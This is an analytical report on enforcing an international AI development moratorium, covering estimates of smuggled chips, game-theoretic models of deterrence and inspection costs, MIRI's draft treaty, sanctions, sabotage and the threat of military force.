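The timetable also depends on when the deal begins. A team member writes in *Additional Research for Plan A* that covert projects would be much more worrying if AI had already automated most of the coding in AI research. A small project could use that AI to make up for a shortage of staff. In the scenario, the deal starts about a year before that point.

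### What smuggling shows

Smuggling under American export controls suggests the group's estimate of hidden chips may be too low. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025 (90% confidence), with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's total compute and more than the scenario's entire covert project has.

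Epoch reached this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and news reports alleged had gone missing or been diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100e. It then allowed for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators had found about a quarter of the total, but the true share might be anywhere from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales and gave about 700,000. The two results support each other to some extent, but both depend on guesses about what investigators and journalists had missed.

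| | H100e | Share of the world's 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's low estimate | 290,000 | 1.4% |
| Epoch's median | 660,000 | 3.3% |
| Epoch's high estimate | 1,600,000 | 8% |

Even the low estimate is as large a share as the top of the AI Futures Project's range for a covert project. The comparison is unfair to Plan A in some ways. Selling smuggled chips was legal in China, and no American inspectors were checking data centres there. Under the deal, both governments would be looking for the chips, and a Chinese company that kept undeclared ones would be breaking Chinese rules unless its government was helping it. The smuggled chips also went to many buyers, and by the 2030s most will be old. But smuggling on this scale shows that knowing how many chips a factory has shipped is not enough to know where they are.

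Epoch notes that when investigators catch a repeat chip smuggler, they often learn about earlier shipments too. A covert project that had to run for years would likewise give inspectors many chances to find it. If they had a 20% chance each year, a project that needs 3.3 years would have a 48% chance (0.8³·³) of staying hidden throughout, and one that needs 8.6 years would have a 15% chance. If governments need a year to stop a project after finding it, they have to find it at least a year before it finishes, and its chances of success rise to 60% and 18%. Faster efficiency gains therefore reduce the number of chips a defector needs and give inspectors less time to find the project.

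### A longer pause, a larger stock of chips

The world would probably keep making chips during a moratorium, if only to run existing models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a leader and a follower that both stop developing AI while their stocks of compute grow. The gap between their best models stays the same, but the longer the pact lasts, the faster the follower could close that gap if it broke the pact. The visible gap is therefore a poor guide to how much time there would be to respond. In the model, compute growth and the cost of monitoring have the largest effects on when the pact becomes unsafe.

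In the paper's main example, the pause lasts 36 months and the follower cheats from the first day. The follower overtakes the leader's frozen models, but the leader resumes work on schedule and is still the first to build AI that outperforms the top human experts, in month 39.6. Whether the follower has defeated the pact depends on whether a temporary lead lets it do lasting harm. The later a follower starts cheating, the less time it has to catch up before everyone is free to resume.

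Growth in the world's stock of AI chips also makes inspection harder. If the world total is 200 million H100e, inspectors have to account for 99.75% of it to be sure that nobody has hidden 500,000. If the total grows to 2 billion, they have to account for 99.975%. Plan A allows this growth despite the added burden, to provide more computing power for safety research. A stricter moratorium could stop chip production and keep the required precision from rising.

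In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, one team member gives a covert project about a 10% chance of building AI better than the top human experts by 2040 without being caught. A colleague sees around a 20% risk that such a project overtakes the deal or comes close enough to force the others to react. Both see a greater risk, about 50%, that the deal itself will break down or seriously weaken within its first decade.

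## Can the threat to resume keep the parties honest?

Inspectors who discover a covert project cannot arrest anyone, so the parties to a moratorium would have to enforce it themselves. Their simplest response to a breach would be to resume their own development. If every party expects that response, the threat alone may keep them honest. Nuclear powers have relied on a similar threat for decades. Some critics think the threat cannot work for AI, because a state that broke the moratorium might win before anyone could respond.

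### Why repetition helps

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, two states that choose only once both break the pact. Suppose instead that they choose every month, and that each keeps the pact until the other breaks it, then never keeps it again. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first month (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 in every later month (2 instead of 3).

Let β be the weight a state gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. The later losses add up to β + β² + β³ + …, which equals β/(1 − β). Keeping the pact is the better choice if this sum is at least 1, which is true when the state cares at least half as much about next month as about this one (β ≥ 0.5).

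Under the folk theorem, which generalises this result, almost any outcome can be stable if the players are patient enough and each gets more than it could guarantee itself if the others all worked against it. Cooperation is therefore possible but not certain, because breaking the pact in every round is also stable.

### Can one player end the game?

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an essay posted online in early 2026, argues that the folk theorem does not apply to superintelligence because, above some level of capability, an AI would improve so fast that rivals could never catch up and would give up trying. The game would end, and nobody would be left to punish the cheat.

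The essay also claims, mistakenly, that the theorem requires some chance of the game lasting forever. If an outside event had a 2% chance of ending the game each month, the game would certainly end eventually, but the risk would reduce β by only 2%. The essay concedes that the theorem can handle such risks. Its stronger point is that here a player chooses to end the game and profits from doing so.

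Patience does not protect the pact against a state that could win permanently by cheating, because a patient state also places more value on a permanent victory. Suppose a cheat has a chance w of winning before the others respond. Winning is worth 10 a month forever, and failing leads to a race worth 2 a month. To a very patient state, cheating is worth 10w + 2(1 − w) a month, compared with 3 for keeping the pact, so cheating is worthwhile only if w is above 12.5%. If winning is worth 100 a month, cheating is worthwhile whenever w is above about 1%. Cooperation is therefore still possible when a cheat could win permanently, but only if the others are likely enough to catch the cheat in time.

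Renault and Ziliotto (2014) note in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* that the usual extensions of the folk theorem do not cover games with several possible permanent outcomes that have different payoffs. A race to superintelligence is such a game. In one of their examples, a player can end the game and keep 0.5 per round. The players could instead share, with one taking 1 per round for N rounds and the other taking 1 per round from then on. If β is the discount factor, which is higher for more patient players, sharing gives each an average of 0.5 only when β^N is exactly 0.5. Sharing is therefore stable when β is 0.5 or 0.707 but not at the values in between, so becoming more patient can destroy it. The example is this sensitive because the first player gains nothing from sharing. A moratorium that made both parties clearly better off would tolerate more variation in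 patience.

*Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, by Khodarinova and Webb, found that letting players walk away from a repeated prisoner's dilemma improves the prospects for cooperation if being on their own is neither too attractive nor too unpleasant. But walking away from a partner is much milder than defeating one.

According to the essay, the pact would also unravel backwards. If everyone expects somebody to cheat just before the threshold, each state has a reason to cheat a little earlier, and so on back to the present. This reasoning is standard for games with a known last round, but it is weaker when nobody knows when the game will end. It also depends on what counts as a stable outcome. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) analyses a prisoner's dilemma of H rounds under a newer definition of stability, in which a player is equally likely to stray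 from its strategy in any round. A player who strays gains once and then loses, on average, (H − 1)/2 rounds of cooperation. With the payoffs above, cooperation is stable if the game has at least three rounds. But the definition doesn't cover a player who cooperates until the last moment and then cheats, which is what people fear from a state close to superintelligence.

### Can anyone tell who is cheating?

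*Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no monitoring could distinguish compliance from secret defection in time, because a forbidden research programme can look like harmless work until it crosses the threshold. In support, it cites an earlier essay by the same author, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, which argues that another year without an AI catastrophe tells people little about the risk, since both optimistic and pessimistic theories predicted such a year. By contrast, each observation of an asteroid bears directly on whether it will hit the Earth.

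Evidence about hidden chips accumulates, as it does for the asteroid, because a secret data centre uses power and employs people. The argument about catastrophe probabilities therefore does not show that inspectors cannot find one. It has more force inside the permitted data centres, where inspectors may be unable to tell whether a rival is using its chips for safety research or to get ahead, as the essay's author pointed out in reply to a commenter.

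The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, offers a partial answer. Companies would reserve a share of their compute for safety research, starting at perhaps 5% and rising to 25%, and publish nearly all the code and results. A company that used this compute to improve its models' capabilities would fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could then mostly check that the work was public, without deciding what kind of research it was. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments, making the experiments less useful.

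Anthropic also expects concealment to be a problem. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes the company as saying that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that the incentive to defect quietly is "enormous". Anthropic added that earlier inspection systems took decades to build.

If concealment only delays detection, cooperation can survive. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) proves a version of the folk theorem for players who have to infer cheating from statistical tests. The longer a cheat can go unnoticed, the more patient the players need to be. In the monthly example, if it takes k months to notice a breach, β^k must be at least 0.5:

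| Months before the others notice | Smallest β that keeps the pact stable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.94 |
| 24 | 0.97 |

The theorem gives a weaker guarantee than the original. A player might still gain slightly by cheating, and the proof does not show that the others would want to carry out the punishment once someone had cheated. The table also assumes that the cheater has not won in the meantime. When winning the prize would end the game, patience helps only if the others can detect the breach and act within the response window.

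### Regret and ruin

The essay's last argument is that when nobody knows the probabilities, a state should minimise its greatest possible regret, meaning the difference between what it gets and what it would have got from the best choice. A state that pauses could lose everything to a rival that wins in secret, while one that defects risks only a limited penalty, such as sanctions or a military strike. The essay concludes that every state should defect, however dangerous it thinks superintelligence is.

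An example with invented numbers shows what this leaves out. Suppose winning is worth 100, the pact 10, losing to a rival 0, being caught −20 and a catastrophe −200.

| What turns out to be true | Regret if the state pauses | Regret if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| A rival is cheating and will win unless this state races | 100 | 0 |
| Rivals are complying and would catch this state | 0 | 30 |
| Rivals are complying and this state would lose control of its AI | 0 | 210 |

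Without the last row, the greatest regret is 100 for pausing and 30 for defecting, so the rule favours defecting. With it, the greatest regret from defecting is 210, so the rule favours pausing. The result changes once a catastrophe is worse than −90, or roughly as bad as winning is good. The essay also calls pausing a "dominated" strategy, which in game theory means one that is worse whatever happens, but pausing is better in two of this table's three cases.

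A commenter on the essay raised the same objection, that a defector that loses control of its AI loses too. Rendall and colleagues think the only chance to stop a hostile AI would come before it became superintelligent. The essay's author replied that the danger makes the prize uncertain but does not make cheating easier to detect.

The same commenter noticed that fear of losing control restrains governments less as a pause succeeds. Once safety research has made superintelligence reasonably safe to build, governments will again be tempted to build it first. The threat to resume may therefore matter most towards the end of the pause, even if fear of catastrophe was enough to restrain the parties at the start.

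### What deterrence costs

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, works out when that threat is strong enough. A leader and a follower can agree to pause, and either can then advance in secret. If the other country fails to respond in time, the cheat achieves a breakout, which ends the game as in the essay. The payoffs are:

| | The follower pauses | The follower advances |
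|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| The leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

These figures assume that each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out by developing AI while the other pauses, in which case it gets all the control. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The pact is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the country that attempts it. Without inspections this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race.

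Now suppose that inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the other country has a response window of w months. If a finding comes within the window, the other country resumes development and both get the 1.0 of a race. The cheat escapes discovery for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay if

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5.

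Solving for the monitoring rate gives

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)] / w ≈ 0.383/w.

With a 12-month window, deterring cheating requires a detection rate of about 0.032 a month. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a secret programme and have only a 32% chance of doing so within the window. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a party that cheats gains only 0.7 if it succeeds (3.2 instead of 2.5) but loses 1.5 if inspectors catch it in time (1.0 instead of 2.5).

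The threat is also believable because, once a breach is discovered, the other country gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by continuing to wait.

In this example, inspections cost each country 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. The pact is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. That is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.9 months. If the window is shorter, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost each country more than it gains from the pact.

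### Why a halted leader has extra time

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader but needs 12 months to catch up if the leader halts. This is because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and there is soon less to copy after a halt.

Suppose the follower is six steps behind and moves one step a month, of which copying provides 0.8 and its own research 0.2. At a constant speed, it would catch up in six months. But copying slows down as the gap closes. When the follower is three steps behind, copying provides only 0.4 of a step a month, and near the end the follower has little more than its own 0.2. If G is the initial gap, a the speed of the follower's own research and δ the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month, the time to catch up is

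T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Here δ is 0.8/6, or about 0.13, and T is 12 months. A follower that did all its own research would need only six.

The model takes as inputs a six-month lead and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months, both from the AI Futures Project, and Gan worked out how much copying they imply. In the full model, which also allows for growing compute and for AI that speeds up research, copying provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share directly.

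A leader that slowed down instead of halting could stay ahead for longer. The follower can never overtake a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. With these numbers, the leader could keep up that pace by using just under 1% of its compute to improve capabilities, compared with 50% at full speed. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, and it would have no time to react if the follower sped up.

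### Why the agreement has a clock

The growth of compute during a pause, which makes a late breach faster than an early one, also makes it more expensive to deter. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with its square root, so a given programme runs twice as fast after a year. If the follower's catch-up time sets the response window and the other country can resume at once, the cost of deterrence rises as follows:

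| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost of inspections | Value of the pact after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0. The window shrinks to the critical 6.9 months at month 18.9. From then on, both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections, even though inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24.

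The date depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pact is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never worth it |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The pact also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader | 25.5 |
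| The leader expects 55% of the control after a race | 10.8 |
| Equal rivals, where a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal rivals, where a 6-month lead is decisive | Never worth it |

Shared safety research helps because it makes the pact more valuable without making a breakout more attractive. If the leader expects to do better in a race, the follower expects to do worse. The follower would then gain more from the pact than before only if the pact's terms improved too. But in the model, the pact divides control in the same proportion as a race would, so the follower gains less by keeping the pact and finds a breakout more tempting.

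The follower in the main example is also quite weak, with its own research only as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow. The Institute for Progress estimates that American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which would put the figure at roughly 6%. In a version of the model where it is about 7%, the window starts at 9.1 months and the pact stops being worth its cost after month 8. Plan A's full pause would last five years, so it would need limits on the growth of compute or much cheaper inspections.

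### How much the result proves

Gan writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, and the other payoffs are illustrative too. Modest changes to these numbers can overturn the result. If a breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require 0.058 findings a month, slightly more than either country would accept even on the first day.

Racing also remains a stable outcome, because if each country expects the other to cheat, neither gains by holding back, however good the inspections are. Practical deterrence makes an honest pact possible, but each country still has to trust the other to hold back.

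The minimum monitoring rate is meant to deter breaches, but one attempted anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% with a 12-month window would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pact. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on inspections, a breach at the start of the pause would succeed 51% of the time. Those odds may be enough to deter governments that weigh costs and benefits as the model assumes, but they offer poor protection against a reckless one.

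The gain from a successful breach is less clear, since the leader still finishes first in the 36-month example described earlier. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The follower might still benefit from using its better models before the leader catches up. RAND has also modelled a case in which better technology leads to wider use and more hardware, and these turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

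The inspectors in the model never raise a false alarm. If real inspectors had a 1% chance of raising one each month, there would be a 30% chance of at least one false alarm during a 36-month pause. A party that resumed development in response would end a pact that nobody had broken.

The benefits of the pact are also uncertain. In the simulations, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, 27% after a 12-month joint pause and 7% after a 24-month one. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by intervening to stop it. If the other country continues until it finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%.

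### When nothing deters the defector

A government that sees no danger in AI has little to fear from a race. With the risk of catastrophe set to zero, Gan's formulas value the pact at 2.8, a breakout at 4.2 and a race at 2.2, so the pact's only advantage over a race is a saving of 0.6 in costs. Inspectors would need a 70% chance of catching such a government in time, instead of 32%, and at the assumed price it would accept the necessary inspections only if the response window were at least 54 months. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* raises the concern that a pause would favour this kind of defector, the one most willing to cut corners on safety.

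The threat to resume can also fail if governments fear a race too much to carry it out. Suppose they accept the simulation's figures, an 80% chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3% with a 36-month pause. If the follower cheats at the start, the leader would rather wait than double the danger by racing. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. Inspections become too expensive after month 10.4, so the pact is stable only between those two points, for about four months.

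In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is believable from the start. But the pact then prevents so little harm that it barely justifies what governments give up for it, and almost immediately it no longer does. With sacrifices of this size, the threat to resume works best when governments fear a race enough to make them, but not so much that they would never start one.

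Detection can limit the damage even when it does not deter cheating. A leader that resumes before the follower has caught up keeps its lead if its research then moves at least as fast as the follower's. The follower needs less time to catch up as the pause goes on, so inspectors have to detect cheating faster. A ten-month delay in detection is acceptable at the start, when the follower needs 12 months, but too long a year later, when it needs 8.6. The parties could also agree to end the pause earlier, so that a party that cheated late would not have time to overtake anyone.

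But a party that carries out the threat also ends the moratorium. The cheat may not win, but the others are back in the race they signed the pact to avoid. Aarne and Petrie warn that this race could be especially fast and dangerous, because parties to an agreement based on inspections would keep large stocks of chips and could switch them to forbidden work immediately. Chips with built-in restrictions would prevent this, but a state that got around them would gain a bigger advantage while its rivals were still restricted.

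Aarne and Petrie think a moratorium could survive a breach if the cheating party had not gained too much. That party could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to regain trust, though the discovery of one secret data centre would make the others wonder how many more there were. Breaches also vary in seriousness, from refusing a single inspection to training a forbidden model in secret. If a party's only response is to resume development, it must either ignore minor breaches or give up the moratorium over them.

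## What can the others do to a country that refuses or is caught?

The parties need ways to put pressure on a defector without giving up the moratorium, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty that sets out many of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far below the scale of today's frontier models, and require inspections of every cluster with more than the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The United States and China would lead the coalition through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree.

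The drafters expect some countries to stay out at first. In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team admits that a single incautious project in a country outside the agreement could undo the caution and sacrifice of all the parties. They estimate that a halt by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt by the two countries, with no enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. Enforcement would have to extend the halt to the decades that MIRI thinks safety research may need.

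### Rewards for joining

The mildest measure is to make membership worth having. Under the draft, only members may own large clusters or chip factories, and they could use the coalition's computers for permitted work. Richer members would pay for most of the early monitoring, since small countries might otherwise stay out to avoid the expense. The Governance Team worries that companies outside the treaty, free of its costs, would undercut those inside it, which would lobby their governments not to join. It therefore suggests that members ban imports of AI services from non-members.

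These offers should appeal to a country that wants to use AI or host data centres more than it wants to lead AI development, but they matter little to a government that expects superintelligence to give it power over everyone else. The United States and China already have most of what the coalition could offer.

### Denying chips and expertise

A country that turned the offer down would struggle to get AI chips or the machines that make them, because the treaty presumes that members will refuse to sell it either. So few firms can produce advanced chips that these refusals could stop almost any country that starts without a large stock. Non-parties could still rent chips inside member countries, where inspectors would see what the chips were doing, but the coalition could end those rentals too.

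Denying new chips to a country that already owns many works slowly. The Governance Team counts on the existing chips wearing out or becoming obsolete, which takes years. China could complete a frontier training run with its existing chips long before then.

The treaty also forbids members to assist banned research anywhere, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. This rule is meant for cases such as a company in one country hiring an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop its own part of the work. The Governance Team wants researchers to risk arrest if they move abroad to evade the ban, and would pay former AI developers to do safer work. One precedent for such payments is a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

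Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and cite the head of an Amazon research lab who would trust fewer than 150 people with the compute for a frontier model. If expertise is that scarce, a small state without its own specialists would struggle to recruit them. The ban would have much less effect on a country such as China that trains its own researchers, and it could not stop any country from using methods that are already public.

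### Catching a member, and letting one leave

A party that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. It can then ask for a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves, the suspect has 24 hours to open the site, and in the meantime officials may watch it and search anyone who leaves.

But the Council has to be unanimous, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft compensates by letting both countries run their own intelligence operations and receive all the coalition's data. The formal procedure would therefore work mainly on the other members. For them, it provides responses short of ending the pact, such as extra monitoring or the surrender of some chips.

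A member may leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its chip-making machines, and afterwards the others may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence. These terms would keep a state from leaving in order to race if it complied with them, but such a state would have every reason not to. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

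One proposal is for the parties to set up stronger safeguards in advance. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that can permanently disable the chips, or use chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Plan A contains a similar idea. These devices might be the best hope against a nuclear power, because nobody would have to attack its territory. But each government could also use them to cripple the other's AI industry in an unrelated dispute, which gives both a reason to refuse them.

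### Trade sanctions

Economic sanctions have a mixed record against nuclear programmes. The UN Security Council imposed several rounds on Iran and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015, but sanctions did not stop North Korea. Sanctions over AI would work best against a country that depends on trade and is still years from the frontier. The Governance Team notes that most countries with many advanced chips rely heavily on the United States, China or both, so joint sanctions by those two would be hard to withstand.

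A defector only months from success might endure the sanctions until it had finished. If the defector were China or the United States, it could veto any Security Council measure, and the other country would have to give up trade that its own economy relies on to impose sanctions.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Sabotage works faster than sanctions, and states might resort to it even without a treaty. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (an AI entrepreneur) argued that any great power would disable a rival's AI project before it produced a superintelligence that could dominate them. They expected the state to start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and to use missiles only as a last resort. If both sides expected this, they argued, neither would try to dominate the other. They called this standoff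 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) acknowledges that the comparison is loose. Nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has finished building the superintelligence.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) adds that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. It lists earlier cases of sabotage, including the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme. But sabotage can delay a determined state without stopping it. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges. Shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could still have produced enough weapons-grade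 uranium for a bomb in two to three months.

Researchers at RAND doubted that the threat would work between great powers. Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025) reports their point that cloud computing makes a project unlikely to depend on a few central sites that an attacker could knock out. One of them, Mazarr, restates the case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

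The RAND group's other main objection was that a country's progress in AI is hard to judge from outside. Governments struggled to learn how far their rivals' nuclear weapons programmes had got, and software leaves fewer visible signs. Without a clear point at which to attack, each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and a misjudgement could start a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes the same objection.

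Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier data centres are still too large and too hot to bury easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They propose a red line at AI research that runs without humans, but argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. They think the race to superintelligence creates the danger of a misjudged attack, with or without MAIM.

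A moratorium would reduce the need to judge how close a rival is to superintelligence, because an undeclared cluster would be a breach whatever its owner was using it for. Inspectors would also know where the declared chips were. But if a superpower openly left the pact, its opponents would still face hundreds of targets.

Hendrycks and Khoja report that RAND's Iskander Rehman and colleagues also argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a state, because giving up its project would lose it about as much as sabotage would. Suppose winning is worth 100, the project costs 10, and sabotage succeeds with probability s. Carrying on is then worth 100(1 − s) − 10 on average, and giving up is worth 0, so carrying on is better unless s is above 90%. If failure also brought a further loss of 100 from sanctions, that threshold would fall to 45%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that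 the threat forces a racing state to spend heavily on protection. Raising the project's cost to 30 would lower the threshold from 90% to 70% even without sanctions, though better protection would also make sabotage less likely to succeed.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates how likely Chinese sabotage would be to slow the United States down if the United States were ahead in AI. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China did expect that, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The inputs are one analyst's judgement, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step it depends on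 is fairly likely.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, other countries would be left with only the threat of missiles, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

### Military force

The MIRI treaty allows members to use force, called "protective actions", as a last resort. A member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The member must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not annex territory or overthrow the government. The other members promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a target outside the treaty has made no such promise.

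Scher and colleagues cite two bombing campaigns as precedents. The 1998 bombing of Iraq followed its obstruction of UN weapons inspectors. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that even a leader who saw no danger in superintelligence would hesitate to defy a coalition that included the United States, China and Russia. That is plausible for a small state, but it assumes that the great powers are on the same side.

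A threat of force is believable only if carrying it out would make sense. Let r be the risk of catastrophe from the defector's project, s the chance that a strike ends the project, and w the chance that the strike leads to a major war. A government that considers the war as bad as the catastrophe should attack only if r × s is greater than w. The numbers below are invented:

| Target | r | s | r × s | w | Does a strike make sense? |
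|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small state with one large data centre | 15% | 90% | 13.5% | 1% | Yes |
| Nuclear power with many sites | 15% | 30% | 4.5% | 10% | No |
| The same nuclear power, more dangerous project | 50% | 30% | 15% | 10% | Yes |

A threat to use force against a nuclear power is therefore believable mainly when it comes from a government that thinks catastrophe very likely. MIRI's researchers think so, but few governments have shown that they agree. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might push leaders into such a war. In a passage that Import AI (2025) quotes, they write that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they expected AI to leave them at the mercy of enemies bent on their destruction and believed that an attack would work without leading to general war. They add that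 AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites, which makes success harder to count on.

Some analysts would rather prepare for attacks than threaten them. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to strike each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and harden its own. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one country could seize control. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first and does not try to limit the pace of AI.

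If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, a defector would gain less from a head start and the others would have less reason to attack. But a country that hid and hardened its data centres would be harder to hold to a moratorium, as well as safer from a surprise attack. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM should instead want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and cybersecurity below the highest level.

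### Who would carry out the punishment?

Punishing a defector burdens the country that does it, while every party benefits if the defector stops. Enforcement is therefore itself a public good, and each party would prefer to leave it to the others. The MIRI treaty permits protective actions but does not require anyone to take them, and it only encourages members to help monitor non-parties.

How much cooperation enforcement needs depends on the measure. Sanctions need many participants, because a defector can buy from any country that keeps trading. Denying chips needs fewer, since only a handful of suppliers matter, though any one of them could spoil the effort. One strong military can strike a small state alone. By Olson's rule, a large country may be willing to enforce the moratorium by itself if its own share of the benefit is big enough. The United States and China fit that description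 because they would lose the most influence to a successful defector.

The Governance Team argues that one country's defection could lead to others. Members with their own chips may abandon the treaty and join the race if they are not certain that the other members can stop a rogue project.

Members could also be too willing to punish. Under the treaty, any member may attack when it judges the evidence credible, and the Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards. This recreates the unilateralist's curse, in which the most alarmed member decides for everyone. The risk of a mistaken attack therefore grows with the number of members able to strike. Requiring the Council's approval first would reduce that risk, but the United States and China could then each protect a friendly defector.

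Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat openly makes it less likely that anyone will have to carry it out, and lets the treaty limit force that states might otherwise use without restriction. Whether the remaining danger of war is acceptable depends on the alternative. Delaney observes that someone who thinks safety research has little chance of succeeding without a long pause may accept a risk of escalation that others would find unreasonable.

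### Does enforcement require a surveillance state?

Critics of Plan A said tracking the world's AI chips would create an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the proposed rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Manufacturers and pharmacies have to register, accept inspections and record their sales, which annoys doctors and patients but leaves most people alone. AI chips should be easier to regulate, because fewer, larger companies make them.

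The rules would not cover ordinary computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, and nobody could secretly use that many. If production of consumer devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax the devices or redesign their chips. The plan would, however, ban training new open-weight models after 2030, which Alexander considers a real loss of freedom.

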